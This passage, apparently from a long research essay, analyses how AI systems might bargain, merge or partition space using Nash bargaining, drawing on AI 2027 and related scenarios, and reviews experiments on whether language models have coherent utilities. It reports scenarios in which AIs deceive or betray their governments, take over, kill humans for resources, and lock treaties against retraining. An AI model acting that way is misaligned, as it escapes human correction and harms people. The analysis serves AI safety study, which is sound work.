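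With a 60 percent chance of victory, the cautious party is stronger but still gets less than half. It would need about a 63 percent chance to get an equal share.

Elara-3's concern for human life lowers its share further. Suppose it considers a deadly war no better than getting no space. If the other side expects to get a fraction d of space by fighting, the Nash solution gives that side (2 + d)/3. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over at only 10 percent. With d = 0.1, they get 70 percent and Elara-3 gets 30, close to the scenario's 75 and 25. Part of the gap between the two sides' shares reflects a threat rather than caution, because the two AIs have built up weapons to use if talks fail, which makes the weapons similar to the button.

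The split also depends on the number of parties. If the three AIs were separate parties that would all get nothing without a deal, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would each receive 40 percent and Elara-3 would receive 20. The scenario contains no such calculations, and its 50-25-25 split looks like round numbers chosen for the story. But the theory does support the scenario's claim that a stronger side can end up with much less than half.

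Whether Elara-3 made a bad bargain depends on how much the people it represents value space. With square-root utility, a quarter of space gives them half the value they could get from all of it. The scenario ends by counting three fourths of humanity's potential as lost, which treats value as linear in space. If that is right, Elara-3 negotiated with the wrong utility function. Leaving aside the deaths, an AI bargaining at 60-40 odds for people with linear values would have obtained 58 percent instead of 47, but only by being more willing to fight.

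### The space deal in AI 2027

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* also results in a partition. OpenBrain abandons Agent-4 and eventually builds an aligned superintelligence, Safer-4. DeepCent-2 then secretly offers Safer-4 a deal.

| Scenario | Parties | Result | Role of Consensus-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 | No separate shares | Pursues both parents' goals |
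| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 | Safer-4 gets most of space, DeepCent-2 the rest | Enforces the division |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Elara-3, Deep-2 and Agent-4 | 25, 50 and 25 percent of space | Enforces the division |

Safer-4 gets the larger share because it and the United States are more powerful than DeepCent-2 and China. The AIs settle the exact figures, which the scenario doesn't give, by a process closer to game-theoretic calculation than to haggling.

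This outcome doesn't have to conflict with the one in the 2026 scenario, where the stronger side gets only a quarter. With square-root utility and an 80 percent chance of winning, a cautious party still gets 67 percent of space. Safer-4 might have a bigger lead than Elara-3, or a better defense against weapons of mass destruction.

The deal also includes a trade in which DeepCent-2 leaves Earth to Safer-4, because it cares little about what happens there. If Safer-4 wants to replace the Chinese government with one loyal to the United States, DeepCent-2 will agree in exchange for an extra few percent of space. Both parties do better when each thing goes to the one that values it more, and they achieve this without merging their values.

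### When would AIs merge instead of dividing space?

A partition suits parties that have linear values and want the same resource. Agent-4 and Deep-2 agree on a ratio of two to one, and a treaty can state it. If their values are exactly linear, a weighted sum can't single out that ratio, as in the example of the 100 tonnes of metal. The AIs would have to add a rule about shares, which would make the successor something like an enforcer.

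A party that is unsure of its own goals also has reason to prefer a partition. Agent-4 hasn't decided which of its drives it endorses. With its own quarter of space, it can keep thinking and change its plans later. If it merged, it would have to decide beforehand or trust the successor to decide correctly.

AIs have more reason to merge when they share goals. In an invented example, two AIs have 100 units of resources each. Each AI values a unit spent on its own private goal at 1, and a unit spent by either AI on a shared goal at 0.8. Acting separately, each spends everything on its private goal and gets a value of 100. A merged successor would spend all 200 units on the shared goal, which is worth 160 to each. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* finds that coordination increases spending on shared goals under most of the kinds of utility function it examines. It also notes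 that people may share a goal that is worthless or bad, such as sadism.

AIs that had divided their resources could still sign a contract to fund the shared goal together, but someone would have to enforce both the contract and the division. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an episode of the podcast AXRP, the legal scholar Peter Salib describes a very simple division between humans and misaligned AIs, in which the AIs get Jupiter, for example, and the two sides ignore each other. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article Salib worked on, argues that this would not last under current law, because each side does best by permanently disabling the other, whatever the other does.

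A partition may need an enforcer that is stronger than any of the parties and lasts as long as they do. A merged successor needs no enforcer, since its parents have given up everything. But an enforcer is simpler to design, because it only has to recognize who owns what, while a merged successor has to contain an accurate version of each parent's values. The AIs in the 2026 scenario are fairly but not entirely confident that they have designed even an enforcer correctly. The simpler design doesn't make a mistake any less serious, because an AI with the wrong goals would then control most of the world's chips.

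### Would merging AIs still need laws?

Dai pointed out in 2019 that AIs that can merge would not need the shared laws that Robin Hanson hoped would protect humans. Dai concluded that trying to help current legal institutions last into the AI era would probably be futile. Even if humans survived as retirees, Dai added, most of the universe's potential value would probably be wasted.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the merger leaves no other AI whose property Consensus-1 has to respect. Consensus-1 lets humans live in luxury while it builds up its position, then kills them when it needs the space.

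One reply on LessWrong was that efficient trade leads to the same kind of outcome as a compromise utility function. AIs that bargain well under a system of law could therefore do as well as AIs that merge. They would have a reason to keep the law if merging had greater drawbacks, as it might if replacing the chips takes a year and most of the world's AI has to stop for part of that time.

The partition scenarios come closer to what Hanson had in mind. The agreement that keeps Deep-2 out of Agent-4's quarter of space also keeps it out of Elara-3's, so humans benefit from a rule that the AIs need among themselves. But humans get their quarter because a powerful AI bargained for it, and the AIs do not adopt human law. In this scenario, no AI bargains for the Chinese government, because Deep-2 betrays it.

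*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes keeping peace between humans and AIs through law that covers both. If AIs could make contracts, own property and sue for damages, the two sides could make many small trades over a long period, and each would lose future gains by attacking the other. In principle, this argument would also apply to a merged successor, because it doesn't depend on how AIs deal with one another. But it requires humans to have something worth buying. By late 2029 in the race ending, only a few niche industries still trade with the robot economy, for instance by collecting unused equipment to sell as scrap, so a merged successor has little to lose by ending the trade.

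### Can an AI that humans can correct take part?

Dai also worried in 2019 that a corrigible AI, which humans can shut down or change, seems unable to merge with one that isn't. If humans could still rewrite the successor, they could remove the other AI's goals from it, so the other AI would refuse to merge. If they couldn't, the corrigible AI would have helped take away their control.

The scenarios fit this pattern, although they don't give it as a reason. The one full merger is between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, which only appear to answer to humans. Safer-4 and Elara-3, which do work for humans, divide space instead. A partition lets people keep correcting their own AI within their own share.

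Corrigibility may therefore prevent an AI from merging but still allow it to make a deal. The AI would mainly lose the gains from shared goals and the savings on enforcement. If contracts become as reliable and require as few resources as Forethought expects, the loss could be small.

A corrigible AI is also at a disadvantage in bargaining because, as the AI Futures Project notes, an AI trained to defer to humans on important decisions acts more slowly and has fewer options. Elara-3 reports its whole discussion to the White House and needs its approval, while Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their own governments only about the arms-control treaty. The White House could in principle approve a full merger too, but it would give up the power to correct its AI in exchange for a fixed weight in the successor, and it would have to describe human values correctly the first time.

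*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023) challenges the premise of both of Dai's worries. It seems increasingly plausible that AIs won't have explicit utility functions, in which case merging their values would be no easier than merging those of two humans. An AI might learn about as much from reading a rival's source code as we learn about a person from an MRI scan. If so, a corrigible AI loses nothing by being unable to merge.

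One answer from the LessWrong discussion of Dai's post is that AIs with clearly separable utility functions might be nearly as capable as other AIs, and would outcompete them because they could merge. *AI 2027* makes the stronger assumption that Agent-4 comes to understand its own neural network and rewrites much of it as readable code. Both are guesses about future systems. Whether today's AIs have goals that could be merged is partly an experimental question, discussed below in the case of current models.

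Even a deal that only divides up space limits humans' ability to correct AI. In the slowdown ending, Consensus-1 puts the treaty above any future orders or attempts to retrain it. DeepCent-2 could hardly accept less, because otherwise American officials could retrain Consensus-1 to take back DeepCent-2's share of space. Under such a deal, the United States would still have an AI it could correct, but most of the world's chips would run an AI beyond anyone's correction.

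## Human factions in the bargain: which values survive a merger

In the Consensus-1 scenarios, humans keep a part of space only where a powerful AI bargains for them. If they do have some weight in a merged successor, how much they benefit depends more on whether their values are satiable, meaning almost fully met by limited resources, than on the size of that weight.

Let the humans' utility rise steadily from 0 to 1 as their resources rise from nothing to a fraction ε of the universe, and then stay at 1. The AI's utility is the fraction of the universe that it gets. The successor gives the humans a weight of w and the AI a weight of 1 − w. Until the humans have all they want, each unit of resources adds w/ε to the total if they get it and 1 − w if the AI does. The successor therefore satisfies them completely whenever

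w/(1 − w) > ε

If a human faction wants one galaxy out of a billion, any weight above about one billionth in the merged utility function is enough, and the AI still gets 99.9999999 percent of everything.

If the humans' values are linear too, with utility equal to the fraction they get, they get nothing at any weight below one half, as with the 100 tonnes of metal. They would therefore get nothing at a weight of 0.01, which is enough to give humans with satiable values everything they want.

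A weight of 0.01 could result from a lopsided bargain. Suppose the humans have almost no chance of winning a war, but the AI would lose 1 percent of the universe by fighting one. If the humans are satiable, the Nash solution implies a weight of about 0.01 for them, ten million times the weight they need. More generally, humans who would surely lose still get everything they want if the AI would lose more than about twice as much by fighting them as by satisfying them. Linear humans in the same position would get half of the 1 percent that peace saves. No fixed weights single out that division, so reaching it would require a partition or a lottery.

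Most human groups contain people of both kinds, so the outcome depends on whether they bargain together or separately. Suppose one negotiator represents all humans, giving a weight of 0.99 to people who want only the Milky Way and 0.01 to total utilitarians, with both utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that nobody gets anything without a deal. The Nash solution gives the humans the Milky Way and the AI all the rest. Once the humans have the Milky Way, their side's utility is already 0.99 and can rise by at most 0.01, so taking more galaxies from the AI lowers the product of the two sides' utilities. If the utilitarians bargain as a separate party instead, they and the AI split the other galaxies equally.

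### When satisfying humans is not cheap

The ε in the formula is what the AI gives up, by its own values, when humans get what they want. That can be much more than the fraction of matter the humans use. If both sides want Earth, and the AI values Earth at 30 percent of everything it could get, the humans need a weight of about 0.23 to keep it.

A more likely conflict over Earth is about time. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling misaligned AIs, estimates that keeping humans alive would delay an AI's industrial expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. A patient AI would count this as a loss of well under a billionth of the resources it will eventually reach, while an impatient one might count a month's delay as a loss of more than a millionth. If several AIs are racing each other to expand, any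 that spares humans might lose a substantial part of what it could win.

The formula also fails if one side hates what the other makes. Let h be how bad the humans would find a universe full of the AI's product, on a scale where their own utopia is worth 1. The successor fills the distant galaxies with the product if 1 − w is greater than w × h. With a human weight w of 0.01, it does so if h is below 99 and leaves those galaxies alone if h is above 99. If h is 50, the humans get their utopia as agreed but still consider the whole future far worse than an empty universe. If the AI loses a fraction k of its possible utility because humans exist, the successor builds their utopia only if w/(1 − w) is greater than ε + k.

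Human values might also stop being satiable as people grow richer, because they spend more on whatever they tire of least. Forethought points out that these wants need not be altruistic. Someone might want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies, or want more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. The date of the bargain therefore matters. In a Nash bargain today, many people might get most of what they want from goods they would soon have enough of. Once they were very rich, their remaining wants would be linear and much harder to satisfy together.

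### How many different people should share power?

If a merger or a division of space reflects only the values of those who hold power, it matters how many people hold it. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) estimates the best number using several simple models. The paper assumes that the correct moral view, meaning the one its author would endorse on reflection, is linear in resources.

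The first model has three kinds of powerholder. Easygoers want something like a flourishing Milky Way and care little about the rest. Bodhisattvas want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse flourishing beings, which the model counts as the right goal. Rivals also want distant galaxies, but for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. After an auction of space, the easygoers hold the nearby galaxies, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant ones. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal resources, the future achieves this fraction of its possible value:

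B/(R + B)

A small group of powerholders probably includes no bodhisattva, and each additional person is another chance of getting one. As the group grows, the fraction approaches the bodhisattvas' share of the combined number of bodhisattvas and rivals. The table applies the formula to a case where one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. Its last column adds a fourth type from the same essay, destroyers, any one of whom reduces the value of the future to zero. The rate of one destroyer per million people is only illustrative.

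| Powerholders | Expected value, no destroyers | Expected value, one destroyer per million people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

Forethought guesses that between 0.1 and 50 percent of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10 to 50 percent of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1 to 100 percent of those start from the right intuitions. Multiplying these guesses puts the share of bodhisattvas, the people who meet all three conditions, between one in a million and one in four. If rivals are roughly as rare, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds about the same expected value, until there are between 100,000 and a million of them. If more than a tenth of people are rivals, a few bodhisattvas make little difference.

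The model describes a partition with trade, and a merger could turn out very differently. A successor with fixed weights would use all the distant galaxies for whichever linear goal had the most weight. Suppose the bodhisattvas have 20 percent of the weight among people with linear values. If their rivals are divided among sixteen goals with 5 percent each, the bodhisattvas get all the distant galaxies, instead of the fifth they would get in the auction. If their rivals all want untouched space, the bodhisattvas get none. Any side that expected to lose would refuse to merge, for the same reason as the staple AI.

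### Goals that everyone shares a little

What if nearly everyone is a rival? People might still have a second goal in common. Suppose each of N people has the utility

x + m × y

where x is spending on that person's private goal, y is everyone's total spending on the shared goal, and m is how much a unit of the shared goal is worth compared with a unit of the private one. Moving one unit to the shared goal costs a person 1 and brings back only m. If all N people do it together, each gets back N × m. They will therefore agree to fund the shared goal only if N is at least 1/m.

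In an example from an earlier essay by Forethought, a million people each own a galaxy and value copies of themselves a thousand times as much as civilizations of happy people. Acting alone, each person uses their galaxy to make copies. If they all agree to build the civilizations instead, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better by their own values.

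A merged successor with equal weights would do this without a contract, as in the earlier example of two AIs with a shared goal. But people might cheat before the merger. Forethought worries that someone who expects a deal could modify themselves to stop caring about the shared goal and leave the others to fund it. If everyone did this, no one would still want to fund the goal. Such a person could also refuse to join a merger unless they got something else in return.

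A goal shared by humans alone would not help against a strong AI with linear values. If humans have a total weight of 0.01 and all want the same use of the distant galaxies, the AI's goal still has 99 times as much weight.

People do not always settle on the most widely shared goal. Suppose ten people, each from a different nation, value a unit of spending on copies of themselves at 1, on their nation's glory at 0.8, and on hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) at 0.11. If each has one unit to spend and all ten fund hedonium, each gets 1.1, which is better than the 1 they would get from making copies. But if they come from two nations, with five people from each, they do much better by funding national glory, which is worth 4 to each of them. Forethought makes the same point with twenty people, two from each nation, but those numbers don't quite support it, because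 a deal among all twenty would give each person 2.2 from hedonium and only 1.6 from national glory.

Forethought guesses that m lies between one millionth and 1, with each power of ten equally likely, so adding powerholders helps until there are about a million. Diversity may also improve people's thinking. A lone dictator might hear only from yes-men, but ten to a hundred powerholders who argue with each other would mostly solve that problem. People with rare values could develop the best case for them and persuade others, which favours having up to about 10,000 powerholders. But if the first model also includes destroyers, at a guessed rate between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million, adding powerholders beyond about 10,000 does harm.

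Overall, these models favour between 10,000 and 1 million powerholders, if they differ as much as randomly chosen living people do. People who seize power together are usually much more alike, so the models would count a hundred colleagues who staged a coup as far fewer than a hundred powerholders. The essay argues that the true optimum is higher, partly because concentrated power is unfair and the ways of getting it tend to favour bad people.

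By this standard, a bargain among two or three AIs has very few parties. If three AIs each had the values of one randomly chosen person, the rates in the table would give an expected 0.03 percent of the possible value. An AI that represents millions of people could do much better, but only if it preserves their rarer goals in the negotiations instead of pursuing only what the majority wants.

### When trade is enough

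William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are cautiously hopeful about trade in their 2025 essay for Forethought. They doubt that most people will come to share the correct moral view and act on it, even with superintelligent advice. They think a mostly great future is more likely if a smaller group does so, perhaps as few as one person in a million (weighted by power), and can trade with everyone else.

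Trade works best when the parties want different things. One group might want planets suitable for life, and another might want beautiful regions of space left alone. Some care most about our own solar system, and some would rather have resources soon. Some would accept a galaxy that aliens may already have settled, if they could give up less for it because of the risk. A minority that cares about the welfare of digital minds could give resources to an indifferent majority in exchange for treating those minds well, provided that doing so takes few resources.

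Trade works worst between people who want the same resources for slightly different purposes. In an example from the essay, Annie and Bob both care about worship but serve different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Although Annie's values look closer to Bob's, she would probably gain more from trading with Claudia, because no single act of worship can serve both gods.

If the correct view is linear, the outcome depends heavily on how much its supporters own before trading starts. Few people other than altruists care about distant galaxies today, so altruists could probably buy them cheaply. But reflection and great wealth might later give many others linear values too. Forethought guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear values as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is an altruist, altruists would make up 1 percent of those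 bidding for distant galaxies. In the auction model, they would achieve about 1 percent of the possible value, compared with 50 percent when bodhisattvas and rivals are equally common. They would achieve even that 1 percent only if they all agreed with each other and had the right goal.

Satiable views have much better prospects, but their supporters still need an arrangement that lets them trade. Under majority rule, for example, the majority could ban something that it has no use for but that a minority values highly. Carrying out threats could also destroy much of the gain from trade.

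### Values with no share of power

None of this helps people whose values no powerholder shares. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined the common intuition that such people are safer in a future with many powerful agents than in a future with one. The background worry is value fragility, the idea that if one agent pushes the world as far as it can towards its own goals, someone with even slightly different goals will find little of value in the result. Carlsmith asks why more agents would help and doesn't find a strong answer.

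Suppose several AIs divide the universe and fill their parts with paperclips, staples and thumbtacks. Someone who cares about none of these is no better off than if paperclips were everywhere, and a merged successor that makes all three would be just as bad. A large group of agents might happen to include one that shares this person's values, but then those values would have a share of power. The models of moral diversity depend on this possibility and put the odds at one person in 10,000 or one in a million. If only a nearly exact match is good enough, the real odds could be far lower, and a million powerholders might not include anyone close enough.

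Carlsmith also considers whether rivals might keep each other from pursuing their goals to such extremes, and whether agents who have to live alongside each other might create something healthier than a set of private territories, as in an ecosystem. He thinks this is worth exploring but can't say how it would make the future better for an outsider. The benefit to outsiders is clearer if some powerful agent is "nice", meaning that it cares how things go by other agents' standards, because it would then use its share of power partly for them.

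Value fragility also affects what AIs would agree to. An AI that expects a human-run future to contain almost nothing it values has more reason to risk a takeover. Carlsmith therefore suggests that credible commitments to share power could make conflict less likely, even if the humans making them don't particularly like the AI's goals.

### What would give humans any weight?

Human factions could trade with the AIs. By the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that this law assumes that both sides continue to exist. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something after cars arrived, but their work could be worth less than the hay they ate. Similarly, an AI might get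 more of what it wants by using Earth's sunlight itself than by leaving it to humans and trading with them.

Trade might also stop even if everyone respects each other's property. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models agents that spend a fixed fraction of their money on each other's products and the rest on producing for themselves. If two agents buy everything from each other, each ends up with half the money. An agent that switched to making nearly everything itself would eventually hold nearly all of it, so it keeps buying only if the other's products are worth at least twice as much to it per dollar as its own. With three or more agents, there are equilibria in which the weaker ones buy nothing from much stronger ones and get no benefit from them. Humans in that position would keep their own economy but could not bargain by threatening to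 stop trading.

Humans probably have more leverage before anyone knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates this with two great powers, each of which has an even chance of getting 10,000 units of resources and otherwise gets 1. If each power's utility is the logarithm of its resources, that gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much rather agree on 5,000 each. Both would still accept an even split until one side's chance of winning passes about 92 percent.

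An AI with linear values would drive a harder bargain. At even odds, it expects just over 5,000 units from the gamble, so it would turn down an equal split. But it would accept slightly more than half, and the humans would agree, since they would settle for just over 100. Even with a 99 percent chance of winning, the AI would accept about 9,900 units, leaving nearly 100 for the humans. The gamble would then be worth only about 1.1 units to them. So a deal remains possible for a long time as the AI's odds improve, but the most the humans can get keeps shrinking. The two sides would also need a way to enforce the deal once the AI is strong enough to break it.

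Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* likewise focuses on deals with early misaligned AIs, because powerful AIs that always benefit from more resources would ignore a modest offer and try to take over. Humans might have to offer such an AI a substantial fraction of control over the future, plus something extra because it can't be sure they will keep their word.

Some AIs might be satisfied with much less. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a grader to give its work a high score, which its developers could easily arrange. This reverses the roles in the opening example, so the humans keep nearly everything. Satisfying such AIs stops being a solution once they are vastly more powerful than humans. Carlsmith's analysis suggests one reason. An AI that already gets 99 percent of what it could want might still take over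 for the last 1 percent, if doing so is easy, safe and compatible with its other values.

### Would AIs care about humans for their own sake?

Humans with no bargaining power could still have weight if the AIs freely give it to them. Yudkowsky calculates in an essay for MIRI that Earth takes up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sky as seen from the Sun, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay. Similarly, an AI with no concern for humans gives them a weight of zero, so it has no reason to leave the gap, however small the loss ε is.

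A reply to Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* gives a similar guess, that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. The disagreement is therefore about whether AIs would care about humans enough to give up even that much. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly nice"?* names Soares and the AI researcher Paul Christiano as the main participants and describes the question as unresolved.

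Christiano argues that humans use more than a millionth of their resources to help weaker creatures, and that there is no good reason to expect AIs to care a million times less. Values with many loosely related parts have many chances to include a little kindness, and a little kindness is such a small handicap that selection would hardly remove it. AIs also learn from human examples and get rewards for appearing kind. Christiano grants that training an AI for long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap would eliminate that kindness.

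Soares agrees that a trillionth of the universe, spent in exactly the right way, would probably give existing humans a good future. But an AI could care about the preferences of weak agents in many ways, and most of them might not keep humans alive and well. It might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful people would survive. It might also spend the resources on something similar that it likes better, much as humans might teach a young alien species about friendship instead of giving it what it asked for.

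Redwood Research thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that AIs that had taken over would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive. This includes AIs that would do so because someone else rewards them, such as aliens they later meet or participants in a compromise like Oesterheld's. Redwood gives about a 70 percent chance that such a motivation exists and is strong enough to prevent deaths from industrial expansion. AIs might still kill many people during the takeover. Redwood expects about half of all living people to die if misaligned AIs take over, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. One commenter on Redwood's post gave no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that AIs would care even a little.

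Small differences in how much an AI cares about humans could determine how they survive. Redwood Research estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of all resources, while keeping people only as uploads, digital versions of their minds, might take about a trillionth. An AI willing to set aside the smaller share but not the larger could scan everyone's brain and then use the planet for something else.

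## Experiments with current AI models: stable goals, bargaining and merging

One objection in the Consensus-1 case was that AIs may have no explicit utility function to merge. Today's language models have none. Each has billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and nobody can identify which ones encode its goals.

In reply to this objection, Dai suggested that AIs may not need to write down their goals. They could isolate the parts of their neural networks that encode their values, and a successor could maximize a weighted average of those parts' outputs. Dai added that the parties would probably still have to look inside the networks to settle the weights, which brings back the problem of missing units. In a later discussion, one commenter expected self-improving AIs to end up with explicit values anyway, because such values are harder for others to manipulate.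 This would be easiest for AIs with simple values, so a paperclip maker might be better at merging than an AI with something like human values.

Matthew Barnett, who has argued against treating future AIs as a single unified agent, points out that AIs can be more or less able to coordinate. Today's AIs can't merge, and Barnett expects humans to hand over control when AIs coordinate only modestly better than people. Power would then concentrate gradually, and people could notice and pull back. A critic replied that gradual progress can still end with AIs that act as one. That seems right, but it doesn't address Barnett's point about warning time. If the ability to coordinate grows gradually, current models might already show early signs of it.

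### Do a model's choices fit a utility function?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and saw each pair in both orders. The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because models don't always give the same answer, each utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ, and the chance that a model picks x over y is

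Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If x's mean is 1 higher than y's and both spreads are 0.5, the model should pick x about 92 percent of the time.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the average value of its prizes, as expected-utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option over 60 percent of the time.

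In an experiment that bears directly on Dai's reply, Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that take a network's internal activity as input, to predict the utilities. In larger models the probes did nearly as well as utilities fitted to the choices themselves, so information about what a model prefers can be easily extracted from inside the network. However, a probe can predict a preference without identifying the part of the network that produces it, and a successor would need that part.

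The fitted utilities don't supply a common unit, so two AIs would still have to bargain over weights.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of more capable models resemble each other more, so these models might have less to bargain over. But similar utilities don't guarantee compatible goals. GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of many humans, and two AIs that each put themselves first have opposing interests. GPT-4o also discounted future money hyperbolically, which means steeply at first and then more slowly. People who discount this way often make plans that they later want to reverse, so an AI that does the same might regret the terms it had written into a successor.

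### How much depends on the question?

The most widely quoted finding in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked the same model to compare lives from 11 countries. It again favoured some countries over others when it answered on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" for every pair when the scale had five points and a neutral midpoint.

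An agent can have a utility function and still be indifferent between some options. But the result suggests that forced choices can make a tie-breaking habit look like a value. An AI negotiator would presumably give up such a habit without asking for anything in return.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested coherence more stringently. They took outcomes from the 2025 study and had an AI write three weaker and three stronger versions of each to make a seven-step "value ladder". After checks, 100 ladders remained. Models compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A coherent model's chance of choosing the ladder's outcome should never fall as that outcome gets better.

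Across 16 model configurations, 59.5 percent of the ladder comparisons passed. The worst result was 10.1 percent, from a model trained only to predict text, and the best was 80.1 percent, from Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. Yet when models saw two steps of the same ladder side by side, they picked the better one about 97 percent of the time. A model might therefore prefer a better version of A to plain A, and plain A to B, but B to the better version of A, and a trading partner could exploit that cycle.

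The test is strict because a single dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If the six steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5 percent would mean that about 92 percent of individual steps were fine. Other measures in the same study show that choices mostly move in the right direction. So current models have something like a utility function with many small faults, which cluster by topic. Models were most consistent about life and species, and least consistent about religion and personal freedom, where human writers also disagree most.

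Ajayi and colleagues found no steady rise in coherence with model size. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74.3 percent of comparisons, while the larger GPT-5.4 passed only 58.6 percent. Turning reasoning on made more difference than model size, and raised the smallest GPT-5.4 model's pass rate from 25.3 to 58.2 percent.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) partly replicates the original trend with real choices. The researchers had 20 models from 10 providers choose between two tasks and start the one they picked. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles in their choices, with a correlation of −0.67. This weakened to −0.60 when the researchers dropped six models that strongly favoured either the first or the second option listed. For occupational tasks, the correlation after the same correction was −0.25, which could easily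 be chance. Very weak models are clearly less coherent than strong ones, but it is less clear that coherence keeps rising among the strong ones.

The preferences that Wang and colleagues found are also very different from wanting to fill the universe with paperclips. Models avoided tedious work, such as alphabetizing, and questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't like. They preferred explaining concepts to giving relationship advice, and technical work to real estate. All 20 models had similar preferences about questions, but they agreed less about occupations.

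### Do the utilities drive behaviour?

In bargaining theory, an agent acts to get more of what its utility function values. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do this. They first fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The researchers told the models that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model ranked either high or low.

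The promise made no detectable difference to the quality of the work. Across 8,400 pairs of prompts, judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is within the margin of error of 50 percent. The models could have done better, since work done under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8 percent of comparisons. They may not have believed in the sponsor. But their work got worse when prompts tied success to a harmful outcome, so they were not ignoring the stakes entirely.

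This result is evidence against treating the fitted utilities as goals, and it is a more basic problem for the merger model than a few preference cycles. Two AIs that rank outcomes consistently but don't work towards the ones they rank highest would have no reason to fight or to go to the trouble of merging.

Models also describe their own priorities badly. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models medical cases in which they could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers used each model's decisions and stated probabilities to infer the penalties it seemed to assign to a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral. They also asked the model to state these penalties directly. The table shows how often a model's decisions matched the best choice under each set of penalties.

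| Model | Costs inferred from its decisions | Costs it reported | Inferred costs, when the prompt gave the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 24% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% | 58% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 41% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 55% | 91% |

The last column looks like near-perfect rationality, but its inferred costs differ from those in the first column. Stating the probability made the models more consistent and also changed what they seemed to care about. If an AI's apparent goal depends on how someone words the problem, the parties to a merger would first have to agree on which wording counts. The self-reports show that they couldn't settle this by asking the AI.

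Models' answers and actions also differ in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict what they would do in the final round, when no later moves could complicate the choice. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself ended up with, which is the most important quantity for a model of bargaining.

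An AI that negotiates for people needs a consistent picture of their preferences too. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to quantify a person's preferences, such as how much they would pay for a certain flight, apartment or hotel. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. An AI like Elara-3 would have to be far more consistent before anyone trusted it to give human values a fixed weight.

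It is hard to say how much of this carries over to superintelligence. The experiments tested assistants on short questions about outcomes they couldn't bring about, and stronger models have come out since. A future AI might notice its own inconsistencies and remove them, as Agent-4 intends to do. The experiments do show that coherent choices don't guarantee effort or accurate self-description. Harsanyi's theorem requires only consistent preferences, but a merger that two parties negotiate and build requires all three.

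### Negotiations between AI agents

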